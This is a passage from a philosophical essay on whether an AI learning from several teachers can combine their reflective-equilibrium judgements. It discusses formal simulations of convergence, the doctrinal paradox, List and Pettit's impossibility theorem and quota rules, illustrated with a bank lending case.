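Here n is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations, and f is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. The theory has k principles and implies m sentences, including the principles. The penalty a rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted. Because of the squares, small misfits matter very little compared with large ones.

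The achievement function combines the three:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1. Critics have often called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues point out that how conservative it is depends on the weight we give to faithfulness, αF.

Revision alternates between the two halves. The person first keeps their commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. Then they keep that theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest Z. They repeat both steps until neither changes anything, and choose at random when the best options tie. No step can lower Z and there are finitely many combinations, so the process always ends. It can end below the highest possible Z, because each step improves only one half. A full equilibrium, in this model, is a combination with the highest possible Z whose theory implies all the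 commitments and nothing else. (Rawls used "full" for something else, an equilibrium that is wide and that everyone shares.)

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences. Someone starts with three commitments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
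- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The fourth sentence is a general principle, that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third commitments and contradicts the second. Freivogel uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Applying the formulas to some of the theories the person could adopt first gives:

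| Theory | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general principle | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| All three verdicts, as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |
| The verdict about the judge alone | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.863 |

The general principle contradicts one commitment, and the person hasn't accepted it yet, so a is 1.3 and A is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The three separate verdicts fit better, but they need three principles to imply four sentences (the verdict about diverting the trolley implies that the general principle is false), so the general principle scores higher overall.

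Next, the person revises their commitments. If they accept the principle but keep the verdict that the bystander may divert the trolley, Z is 0.966. If they also reverse that verdict, A rises to 1, F falls to 0.938 and Z is 0.994, so they reverse it. Another round changes nothing, and the result is a full equilibrium. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article the example simplifies, also came to think that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

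Many people would instead treat the trolley verdict as a counterexample to the principle. That view, with the three verdicts as its theory, has a Z of only 0.913. It would score higher than the first view only if faithfulness had more than four times the weight of systematicity. The model also cannot record that someone is surer of the trolley verdict than of any general principle. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and think strengths of commitment would be easy to add.

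### One starting point, several end points

Rawls accepted that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the course of their reflection might affect which one they reached, but he set the question aside. Beisbart and colleagues show how one person can reach different equilibria.

Their example has seven sentences, and the first two are rival principles. The first principle implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the negation of 6. The second implies 5, 6 and 7 and the negation of 4. Someone who starts by accepting sentences 3 to 7 has equally good reasons to adopt either principle, so they choose at random. Depending on that choice, they reach one of two full equilibria, which contradict each other on four of the seven sentences.

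In the run that leads to the second principle, the person at first keeps sentence 3 as an extra principle. They later drop it from the theory to make the theory simpler, and then from their commitments, though nothing in their view contradicted it. If an AI pushed a teacher towards simplicity like this, the teacher could lose a judgement merely because it was awkward to fit into the theory.

We can also apply the formulas to the lending case. Suppose someone starts by accepting p, q and u, with no other sentences on the list. Any two of these imply the negation of the third, and the three pairs tie as theories. If the person picks p and q, they give up u and arrive at Ana's view. The other pairs lead to Ben's view and Chloe's. With weights of 0.55, 0.20 and 0.25, which Freivogel also tried, all three views are full equilibria, each with a Z of 0.95. The same person could therefore have reached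 any of the three teachers' views from the same starting point.

With Freivogel's main weights, the process still ends at one of these views, but none of them counts as a full equilibrium. Someone who accepted only p and had no opinion on q or u would have a Z of 0.956. Their theory would be very simple and fit their one commitment perfectly, but it wouldn't help the bank. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) examine outcomes with a single commitment and a single principle, which they call trivial.

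The real Ana, Ben and Chloe didn't choose at random, because each was surer of some propositions than of others. That would break the tie for them, but not for a teacher who was equally sure of the conflicting propositions.

To find out how common such ties are, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points. Of the resulting 26,000 set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (about 77%) led to exactly one.

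That is fairly encouraging for intrapersonal convergence, but Freivogel doubts that it would carry over to real topics. One detailed application of the method to the precautionary principle involves more than a hundred elements, which allow over 10⁴⁷ possible positions and many more chances for ties. Ties are also the only source of path dependence in the model, because the simulated person compares every possible theory at each step. Real people consider only a few cases and principles, and the order in which they consider them may also affect where they end up.

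The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that people can learn about these effects and compensate for them, since psychology is among the background theories a person should consider. People may be able to do this, but the finding about reflection and expertise is a reason to test whether they can.

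### Two people with different starting points

In 2,444 of Freivogel's pairs of starting points, both people had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (about 27%) it was the same one. He considers this rate respectable, given that the arguments and starting points were random.

However, the percentage excludes most of the 13,000 pairs, because at least one person in them had no full equilibrium or had several. The 648 matches are 5% of all pairs. Freivogel argues that we shouldn't blame the method for the results of incomplete reflection, which is a fair reply to Kelly and McGrath. But the excluded cases matter for an AI, because it will often have to work with teachers whose views don't fit together perfectly.

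He also checked whether views were compatible, which is a weaker condition than matching. Two views are compatible if a person could accept everything in both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people reached a full equilibrium, 7% had compatible views at the start and 31% did at the end. Reflection made 27% of the initially incompatible pairs compatible and 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

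The rise from 7% to 31% is the most encouraging result, but it partly reflects people removing their own contradictions. If either starting view is inconsistent with the arguments, the pair automatically counts as incompatible. Ana, Ben and Chloe all accepted p, q and u at the start, yet they were incompatible by this measure.

A second measure, similarity, avoids this problem by comparing two teachers' views proposition by proposition. A proposition counts as a full difference if they contradict each other on it, and as half a difference if only one of them has an opinion on it. Average similarity rose only from 0.46 to 0.57. In the lending case, it falls from 1 to one third, because the teachers start with identical views and end up contradicting one another on two of the three propositions.

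Freivogel thinks systematicity explains the gains, because only a few theories imply a lot from very few principles, so people who want such theories have fewer to settle on. His results with other weights support this only loosely. With faithfulness weighted at 0.10, 31% of end points were compatible when systematicity was weighted at either 0.20 or 0.35, and 57% were when it was weighted at 0.55. But in the last case more of the starting views were compatible too, 18% instead of 5% or 7%. Someone who thinks morality is complicated also won't be impressed if people agree because they all prefer simple theories.

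Freivogel used 30 sets of arguments and every possible starting point to test another criticism, that reflective equilibrium lets people justify anything. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each of seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 starting points if we exclude having no views at all. Across the sets of arguments, a median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and the median number of different end points they reached was 22. At least in this model, the claim that there might be as many end points as starting points is therefore wrong.

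But in all 30 sets, every sentence was part of some end point, and so was its negation. Reflection ruled out most combinations of views without ruling out any individual view. Freivogel doesn't find this worrying, because these end points come from very different starting points. The possible end points from a single starting point almost never covered every sentence and its negation (8 cases out of 30,879). He concludes that we should be pluralists about what reflective equilibrium justifies. So the AI could perhaps give the bank a short list of coherent positions, but some would include p and others its negation.

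### Ten people, one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter are much less optimistic in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). They think Kelly and McGrath were right to doubt that people would converge, but gave a wrong, or at least incomplete, explanation. They argue that even people who start in the same place can diverge, because reflective equilibrium leaves them to decide how to resolve each conflict.

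In the simulations, a case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the principle. Any of the 32 cases can be the centre, and there are four useful levels of tolerance, so there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding the trivial ones in which an agent accepts every case or none. Agents have intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases.

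The agents go through the cases one by one. If an agent has no intuition about a case, or has one that agrees with the principle, it accepts or rejects the case according to the principle. If the intuition and the principle conflict, the agent can move the centre, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. It never revisits a case it has accepted or rejected. The agent loses its intuition about a postponed case before returning to it, which guarantees that every agent reaches some equilibrium.

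Suppose the cases are loan decisions, and the five features are whether the bank heard the applicant, gave reasons, allowed an appeal, checked the file and used the same cut-off for everyone. An agent's central case of a fair decision is YYYYY, with a tolerance of one. Its first conflict is NYNYY, a decision without a hearing or an appeal that nevertheless seems fair. The agent can include it by moving the centre to NYYYY or to YYNYY, and neither is obviously better. The two resulting principles give different verdicts on 8 of the 32 cases. For example, a decision with neither a hearing nor reasons is fair only under the first. Each later case constrains the agent further, and nothing will make it revisit this first choice.

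Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran this with groups of ten agents. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Ten agents who each picked one of the 128 at random would average about 9.7 different ones, so separate reflection seems to have done little to bring them together.

Agents who all started with the same principle agreed more often, but surprisingly, their views diverged more as the share of cases with intuitions increased. More intuitions provided more evidence, but in this model they also created more possible conflicts, which agents could resolve differently. When intuitions followed a pattern, such as every decision that seemed fair including a hearing, agreement was more likely if at most about a tenth of the cases had intuitions. Above that share, the pattern made no noticeable difference.

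Baumgaertner and Lassiter got ten agents to agree reliably only when the agents had the same starting principle, tendencies for resolving conflicts, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Even then, agreement wasn't guaranteed. They consider it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually moved the centre, because there are fewer possible tolerances than centres. But some of these agents became so strict that they accepted no case, not even the one at the centre of their own principle. A bank that followed such a principle would have to call all its loan decisions unfair.

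### Why the two studies sound so different

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they count as success. Freivogel was answering critics who said that reflection achieves nothing, so a rise from 7% to 31% supports his case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter were challenging the assumption that a group will agree, and any remaining disagreement counts against that assumption. They also count two principles as different even if the principles differ on only a handful of cases, but they found that such near misses explained little of the divergence.

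The starting points also matter. Freivogel's pairs began with random and mostly incompatible views, so their agreement had a lot of room to improve. Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave every agent the same principle, so the group could only stay together or drift apart. Ana, Ben and Chloe are closer to Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents, since they began with the same three propositions.

The models also represent different kinds of reflection. Freivogel's agents see the whole topic at once, can change any commitment at any step and prefer simple theories. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents see one case at a time and can't revise earlier verdicts, so an early choice affects everything after it. Their principles all have the same form, and the agents choose between them only by how well they fit the cases. For these reasons, Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against asking which model is better.

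A teacher working with an AI would be somewhere in between. She would meet cases one at a time, but could go back to them, and the AI could show her the alternatives she had passed over. If the AI recorded the points where she could reasonably have chosen differently, it could ask her at the end whether she would still make the same choices. That would probably reduce the path dependence in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, but it wouldn't help with ties like the one in the lending case, where all the alternatives are equally good.

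Even Baumgaertner and Lassiter may be too optimistic in one respect, because they deliberately made it easy for their agents to reach an equilibrium. They expect real people to do no better. Freivogel's pairs also have an advantage, because both people accept exactly the same arguments. Ana and Ben, by contrast, accept the same formula but disagree about whether p and q apply to a human officer as well as to a tool.

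None of this supports a precise estimate for real teachers. Freivogel and Cacean tested four variants of the Beisbart model and found that its behaviour depended so much on the weights and the number of sentences that they could draw no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. The percentages are best read as showing that separate reflection can remove many incompatibilities but can also lead people who began in agreement to disagree.

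### Agents who never meet

In both studies, agents never learn what the others think. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents can share a ranking of features, but they don't tell each other which principle they hold or how they have sorted the cases. The simulations therefore test the strictest form of the per-person procedure. If known disagreement is a reason to keep revising, as Tersman and Scanlon suggest, some of the end points would need further revision once agents compared them, a step that neither model includes.

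Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who communicated would agree faster and more reliably, especially if some were more influential than others. They mention courts, which try to rule consistently with earlier decisions, and teachers who tell students which verdict on a thought experiment is most widely accepted. These examples make it plausible that communication produces agreement, but it is less clear how much that agreement supports the shared view, since a student who adopts the usual verdict because the teacher announced it adds no evidence for it.

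Freivogel leaves open whether interaction would lead to consensus or polarisation. Researchers are developing tools to study this. *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* (Kopecky, 2025) takes an argument-based approach to the social side of belief, using the kind of structure that underlies Beisbart and colleagues' model.

A model that only let agents exchange verdicts would still leave out people's ability to propose new ideas in conversation. Freivogel's agents have a fixed list of sentences and Baumgaertner and Lassiter's have a fixed set of features, so none of them could do what Ana and Chloe did when they thought of using the tool only to approve loans.

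## Can coherent individual views be combined into one coherent view?

Because separate reflection often leaves people with different views, much depends on the aggregation rule that combines them. The obvious rule is a majority vote on each proposition. In the lending case it fails:

| | p | q | u | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chloe | no | yes | yes | yes |
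| Majority | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

None of the teachers has made a logical mistake, but their majority votes combine into a view that all three know to be impossible. This happens because a different pair makes up each majority. Ana and Ben outvote Chloe on p, Ana and Chloe outvote Ben on q, and Ben and Chloe outvote Ana on u.

More teachers wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose that out of 100 teachers, 40 share Ana's view, 35 share Ben's and 25 share Chloe's. Then 75 accept p, 65 accept q and 60 accept u. If a group holds only these three views, its majorities contradict one another whenever each view has less than half the group's support.

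### From courts to committees

In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen credits the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson with recognising the problem in 1837. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager rediscovered it in the 1980s while studying courts with several judges. In *The Many as One*, they describe three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge thinks both conditions hold, another rejects only the first, and the third rejects only the second. If the court votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the defendant is liable. If it votes directly on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox.

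The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem also arises outside courts. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, he asked whether people who have debated the premises of a decision should then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows. He favoured voting on the premises, because he thought a group could justify its authority over its members only by committing itself to reasons that they could contest.

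*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these premises, so two of the three employees accept each premise. A majority vote on the premises would therefore support buying the guard, although all three employees reject that conclusion.

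List and Pettit then stopped sorting propositions into premises and conclusions and looked at whole judgement sets instead (Grossi and Pigozzi 2012, *Judgment Aggregation*). This makes their work applicable to the lending case. The law specifies which questions liability depends on, but the teachers have no rule that makes p and q premises and u a conclusion. Ana reasons from p and q to the rejection of u, while Ben reasons from u and p to the rejection of q.

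### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether a rule other than majority voting could do better. They proved that no rule can treat all people alike, treat all propositions alike, and always turn complete, consistent individual views into a complete, consistent collective view. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, extended the result to many more agendas. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, states a version with these conditions:

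- **Universal domain**: the rule works for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgement sets. A set is complete if, for each proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation.
- **Collective rationality**: the collective judgement set is always complete and consistent too.
- **Consensus preservation**: if everyone has the same judgement set, it becomes the collective one.
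- **Independence**: the collective judgement on a proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition. A stronger condition, **systematicity**, adds that it depends on this in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept p and reject u, for instance, then the group must accept p and reject u, or do neither.

According to the theorem, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective view is always the same person's view. The result requires systematicity for some agendas and only independence for others.

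The proof for the three teachers is short if we assume systematicity. A group of teachers is decisive if a proposition passes whenever all its members accept it and the others don't. By consensus preservation, all three together are decisive. When some teachers accept a proposition, the rest accept its negation, and exactly one of the two must pass. So if we split the teachers into two groups, exactly one group is decisive.

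In the lending case, if every pair were decisive, p, q and u would all pass, so at least one pair isn't decisive. Suppose it is Ben and Chloe. Then Ana is decisive on her own. Chloe can't also be decisive on her own, because if everyone accepted u, only Ana accepted p and only Chloe accepted q, each person's view would be consistent but p, q and u would all pass. By the same argument, neither can Ben. So every group containing Ana is decisive and no other group is, which makes Ana a dictator. If we had started with a different pair, the dictator would have been Ben or Chloe.

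### Which agendas need which condition?

Dietrich and List show that, with systematicity, an agenda leads to dictatorship if it meets two conditions. First, it contains at least three propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent when any one of them is removed. Second, it contains an inconsistent set of this minimal kind that becomes consistent when an even number of its members are replaced with their negations. The lending agenda meets both conditions. The set of p, q and u is inconsistent, but any two of its members are consistent, and replacing p and q with their negations also makes the set consistent. If an agenda failed the first condition, majority voting would always give consistent results. If it failed only the second, a stranger rule would work, which is to accept whatever an odd number of people accept.

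Independence alone is enough to produce a dictator if we can get from any proposition on the agenda to any other through a chain of conditional entailments. Such an entailment holds when one proposition, together with some further assumptions, implies another that the assumptions alone leave open. In the lending case, if we assume u, accepting p implies rejecting q, but rejecting q doesn't imply anything about p or u, so the chain stops there. The lending agenda therefore needs systematicity to produce a dictator. A rule that judges each proposition separately can still work if it makes one of them harder to pass than the others.

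Rankings do have such chains, and Dietrich and List use them to derive Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences. Suppose the AI instead asked the teachers to rank three options: the tool with cut-offs that satisfy p, the tool with cut-offs that satisfy q, and no tool. Ana, who feels surest about p, might rank no tool first, then the p cut-offs, then the q cut-offs. Ben might rank the p cut-offs first, then the q cut-offs, then no tool. Chloe might rank the q cut-offs first, then no tool, then the p cut-offs. Two of the three then prefer the p cut-offs to the q cut-offs, two prefer the q cut-offs to no tool, and two prefer no tool to the p cut-offs. This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, leaves the AI with no majority winner.

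In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List estimates how common these problems would be if every combination of individual judgements were equally likely. In a large group, voting on two premises and voting on the conclusion would give different answers about 25% of the time, and a cycle among three options would occur about 9% of the time. Real opinions aren't distributed like this, so the figures don't predict how often teachers will run into these problems, but they suggest that the contract case isn't a rare exception.

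### Different rules, different answers

Each way of avoiding the contradiction gives up at least one of the conditions. Here is what several rules do with the same three views:

| Rule | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on p and q, then accept what follows for u | p and q, not u (Ana's view) | Treating propositions alike |
| Majority vote on u only | u, with p and q undecided | Deciding p and q |
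| Consistent set with the smallest total disagreement | Three-way tie | Judging propositions separately |
| Two votes needed for p and for q, three for u | p and q, not u (Ana's view) | Treating propositions alike |
| Unanimous vote needed to accept or reject anything | Nothing decided | Completeness |

A premise-based rule, which settles the premises first and derives the conclusion from them, is attractive when everyone agrees which propositions are the premises. Reflective equilibrium has no such fixed order, because it lets people revise a principle that conflicts with a case, as Ben did when he gave up q. The AI could argue that p and q should come first because they are general requirements and u is a verdict about a case, but a rule under which p and q always override u settles in advance what the method leaves open. It also lets whoever chooses the order influence the answer, and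 can reward teachers for misreporting their views on p or q.

A better reason for choosing an order would be that people are more reliable about some propositions than about others. List shows how much this can matter. Suppose the defendant in the contract case really is liable, and each judge has an independent 65% chance of being right about each condition. Each judge then has a 42% chance of correctly judging that both conditions hold. With three judges, a vote on liability is right about 38% of the time, while separate votes on the conditions are both right about 52% of the time. In a very large court, the vote on liability would almost always be wrong and the separate votes would almost always be right.

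Voting directly on the conclusion can also work better than voting on the reasons for it. The board members of a space agency might usually be able to tell that a shuttle is unsafe but disagree about which part is faulty. If they vote on each part, every part may pass. The lending case could be similar, since someone with Ben's experience might be good at judging whether a tool is acceptable but bad at saying which fairness requirement it may break. The three teachers are most confident about different propositions, and the AI has no answer key to check them against.

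Goertzel's search for the closest consistent set is a distance-based rule that chooses the set with the smallest total disagreement. Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's views tie with a total of four each. Moen notes that groups may want to give some propositions more weight. If a disagreement about u counted double, Ana's total would rise to six and Ben's and Chloe's to five each, which would rule out Ana's view but leave the other two tied.

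With more teachers, ties would be rarer. If everyone holds one of these three views, the rule picks the most popular one. In the group of 100, it would pick Ana's view, although 60 people disagree with it. That may be acceptable, but the bank should know that the rule amounts to a plurality vote in this case.

**Quotas.** Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation By Quota Rules*, study rules that accept a proposition when enough people do, with a quota that can differ between propositions. They prove exactly which quotas guarantee various kinds of collective rationality. In the lending case, we can find by counting which quotas stop p, q and u from all passing. A consistent teacher accepts at most two of the three, so three teachers cast at most six votes for them. If the quotas add up to more than six, the three propositions can't all pass. If they add up to six or less, some combination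 of consistent views will make all three pass.

Majority voting sets quotas of two, two and two, which add up to exactly six. Raising the quota for u to three makes the rule safe and yields Ana's view. Raising the quota for q instead yields Ben's view, and raising the quota for p yields Chloe's. The AI therefore needs an argument for its choice of quotas. It could argue that introducing a new way of refusing people loans requires more support than leaving things as they are. Ben would probably reply that the officers' hunches need justification too.

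Quotas become more demanding in larger groups. With 100 teachers, they have to add up to more than 200. If 51 votes are enough for p and for q, then u needs 99. The bank could instead require 67 votes for each proposition, but then the group would accept p, with 75 votes, and reject both q and u, although a majority accepts each. No teacher would recognise the result as their own, because by assumption none of them holds that only p is correct.

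List and Pettit also consider giving one person authority to decide when the majorities conflict, as company directors often do. They suggest letting members appeal if enough of them think the person has used this power badly. The bank's board could play this role, but it would just be choosing among the teachers' views, so it might as well choose openly.

### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting produces a consistent view whenever the teachers' disagreements meet a condition that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls unidimensional alignment. A group is aligned if its members can be ordered from left to right so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle belongs to the majority on every proposition. The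 majority view is therefore the same as that person's set of judgements, and it is consistent because theirs is.

Ana, Ben and Chloe can't be lined up in this way. Each of them is the only opponent of one proposition, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends.

A small change would align the teachers along a single dimension, though they would still disagree about every proposition. Suppose Chloe gave up q as well as p and accepted only u. We could then order the teachers from the strictest about scoring tools to the most permissive as Ana, Ben, Chloe. Only Chloe would reject p, and only Ana would accept q and reject u. The majorities would accept p and u and reject q, which is Ben's view.

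Moen points out that alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. If two more people with Ana's view joined the original three, the group still couldn't line up, because Ana's supporters would take one end of the line and Ben and Chloe would both need the other. But three of the five would share a complete view, so the majorities would be consistent. The AI can therefore check the majorities for consistency directly and, when they are consistent, use alignment to explain why. Whether discussion tends to bring people into alignment is a separate question.

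### Can a group have a public reason?

Perhaps the AI could avoid all this by counting the teachers' votes only on what the bank should do. Ben and Chloe both accept u, so the bank may use the tool, and the teachers needn't give their reasons. But the bank still wouldn't know where to set its cut-offs, and it would have no answer when someone asks why it may use the tool at all.

The bank can use an imperfect tool only if it may violate p or may violate q. Ben thinks the bank may violate q, but Ana and Chloe disagree. Chloe thinks it may violate p, but Ana and Ben disagree. So Ben and Chloe form a majority that accepts, for different reasons, that the bank can use the tool, but a different majority rejects each reason.

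Moen argues that adding up people's public reasons doesn't guarantee the group a public reason of its own. In his example, three regions of Belgium all want their country to share a currency with its neighbours. One wants lower transaction costs, another lower inflation and the third lower interest rates, and each rejects the other two reasons. Belgium then supports the currency unanimously but can't give its neighbours a reason, because two of the three regions reject each one. This can happen even when all three reasons are public in Rawls's sense.

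Convergence theorists can accept this result, and Moen notes that even Rawls and Quong don't require people to agree on their reasons. But someone usually has to write the explanation. On the US Supreme Court, the justices vote on the outcome and a member of the majority then writes the justification, which the others in the majority may reject. Similarly, if an AI drafted the bank's explanation and wrote that equal error rates aren't required, it would be presenting Ben's reason as the bank's, against the judgement of two of the three teachers.

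The appeals rule r avoids this problem because the teachers share an argument for it that the bank can give as its own. If the AI had relied only on their separate reasons, it might have found unanimous support for r and a majority against each reason. This is a drawback of letting people converge on a rule for different reasons, and it matters most when the group has to explain itself to outsiders.

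How much a group needs to agree on its reasons depends on the decision. List compares three cases in which all three members of a group support the same conclusion, each for a reason that the other two reject. Legislators who want to protect a natural habitat can probably do so without agreeing on why. If judges each think that a defendant committed a different crime, they shouldn't send the defendant to prison. But if they each think that a different procedural flaw spoiled the trial, it seems right to repeat the trial, since that protects the defendant. The votes have the same structure in all three cases, so we can't use it to decide whether to follow the group's votes on the reasons or its vote on the conclusion.

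The lending case resembles the prison case in that the tool will refuse people who can reasonably demand an explanation. The stakes are lower, and u permits a whole practice instead of condemning one person. Still, the bank can't leave p and q off the agenda, because it can't set the cut-offs without deciding which of the two to violate.

Some group decisions don't need a collective reason. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care most about the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro's is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but chooses the bistro because it is closer. If they voted on the reasons, they would decide that quality matters most and that the ribs are better, and end up at a restaurant that only Lisa wants. They should go to the bistro, since two of them prefer it. Kornhauser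 and Sager explain that people have the final say over their own preferences, whereas someone making a judgement appeals to a standard that they could get wrong.

An AI learning how long people like its answers to be could therefore count their preferences and ignore the reasons behind them. Ana, Ben and Chloe, however, are making judgements, because each thinks the others are mistaken about what fairness requires.

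### How much does this harm the per-person procedure?

Several of the rules above can combine coherent views into one coherent view. The theorem shows that no rule can always do this while also judging each proposition separately and by the same standard. Someone who believes in reflective equilibrium has a particular reason to give up that requirement, because they think whether a judgement is justified depends on how well it fits with other judgements and principles. Counting the people who accept p, without looking at what else they accept, is therefore a poor way to measure the support for p.

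The theorem is a bigger problem for tools that score statements one at a time, as Huang and colleagues did. Such a tool can keep conflicting statements even if every participant has thought carefully and holds consistent views.

The choice of rule is the more serious problem for the per-person procedure. The teachers may spend hours testing their views, but the answer then depends on whether u needs two votes or three, which none of them has reflected on. The AI could ask them to reflect on the rule too, before they know which view it favours, but they might also disagree about the rule. Moen reports that Gaus expected reasonable people to disagree about which collective procedure is best, since none can be perfectly fair.

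Joint procedures don't automatically do better. If the three teachers' judgements are pooled, the AI still has to resolve the same contradiction. A live discussion avoids the contradiction only if it changes someone's mind or produces a new option. List has proved a related theorem about discussion.

The AI can also use the teachers' degrees of confidence, which these rules don't use. List and Pettit treat a judgement as a yes or a no, and set confidence aside as a different problem. Suppose the AI asked each teacher how likely each of the three views was to be right. Ana and Chloe might each give their own view 80% and the others 10%, while Ben gives his own view 60%, Ana's 30% and Chloe's 10%. Averaging their answers would give Ana's view 40%, Chloe's 33% and Ben's 27%.

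These averages are coherent, because they give the combination of p, q and u no chance of being right. They also break the tie. But averaging requires the teachers to mean the same thing by 80%, and it gives people more influence if they sound surer than they are. And if the AI then accepted each claim that was more likely than not, it would accept p at 67%, q at 73% and u at 60%, and the contradiction would return.

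### Could the AI leave some questions open?

An AI that advises a bank, unlike a court that has to reach a verdict, can sometimes report that its teachers disagree. This is the best defense of the per-person procedure, because an incomplete collective view can satisfy all the other conditions. If the AI accepts only what every teacher accepts, its view will always be consistent and will contain everything on the agenda that follows from it.

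How much unanimity leaves open depends on what is on the agenda. If the agenda contains only p, q and u, unanimity leaves all three open. But the teachers agree about some combinations of these propositions. Ana accepts both p and q, Ben accepts p and Chloe accepts q, so all three accept that the bank must satisfy at least one of them. All three also accept that exactly two of p, q and u are correct. This rules out four of the seven consistent positions, including every position on which the bank may violate both p and q. An AI that added such combinations to the agenda could give the bank much more guidance than one that only reported three disagreements.

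These agreements are somewhat fragile, however. List argues that people who accept the same proposition for incompatible reasons may give it up when they discover this. For example, Ben accepts that the bank must satisfy p or q only because he accepts p. If he came to doubt p, he would have no reason left to accept "p or q".

In a large group, the AI could settle for less than unanimity. List and Pettit report that if a group decides k propositions and accepts only those supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members, the accepted propositions can never contradict each other. For p, q and u, this means more than two-thirds. If 40 people held Ana's view, 30 held Ben's and 30 held Chloe's, then p and q would pass with 70 votes each, and u would stay undecided with 60. But p and q together imply that the bank may not use the tool. If the AI draws this conclusion, it overrules 60 people. If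 it doesn't, it accepts p and q but not their obvious consequence. List notes that, in general, only a unanimity requirement prevents a group from accepting propositions without accepting what they imply.

List and Pettit think most groups that waited for wide agreement would be in "a state of suspended animation". If the bank makes no decision, the existing arrangement continues, which is what Ana wants. The same is true of a legislature that needs a supermajority to change the constitution. The AI can leave u open in its record of what the teachers think, but it should tell the board that the bank will be acting on one of the answers in the meantime.

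## What does discussion change?

Choosing a rule for combining the teachers' views would be easier if they disagreed less by the time the AI applied it. Discussion might help, but people who say a discussion worked can mean different things. Ana, Ben and Chloe might agree on a statement, such as the appeals rule r, without changing their judgements. Or they might change their judgements, for example if Chloe came to accept p. Their judgements might also become better supported, which doesn't require agreement. If Ben learns that loan officers will see the full score, he will have better reasons for whatever he then thinks about p, even if he ends up further from Ana.

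### A theorem about changing minds

To study how judgements change, List treats a discussion as a function. The judgement sets that people hold beforehand go in, and the ones they hold afterwards come out. People may or may not agree at the end. He considers five conditions that a good discussion might seem to meet:

- **Universal domain**: the discussion can start from any combination of complete and consistent judgement sets.
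- **Rational co-domain**: everyone ends with a complete and consistent judgement set.
- **Consensus preservation**: if everyone already agrees about everything, nobody changes their mind.
- **Minimal relevance**: for each person, there is at least one situation in which their view beforehand makes a difference to their view afterwards.
- **Systematicity**: what someone ends up thinking about a proposition depends only on what the members of the group thought about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

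List proves that only one process meets all five conditions, and it is the one in which nobody ever changes their mind about anything.

The proof relies on the theorem that only dictatorships meet similar conditions for aggregation rules. Discussion turns the three starting views into a final judgement set for Chloe, as an aggregation rule would, so her final view must always be the starting view of one particular person, the same one every time. If that person were Ana or Ben, Chloe's own starting view would never make any difference, which minimal relevance rules out. So Chloe always keeps her own view, and by the same argument Ana and Ben always keep theirs.

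Suppose the teachers try to be open-minded by deferring to the majority on each proposition. Ana accepts u because Ben and Chloe both do. For the same reason, Ben accepts q and Chloe accepts p. Each teacher's views were coherent before the discussion, but all three now accept the same contradiction. Someone who measured only agreement would miss this and judge the discussion a complete success.

If they were more cautious and adopted only what all three accepted beforehand, each would end up with no opinion on p, q or u.

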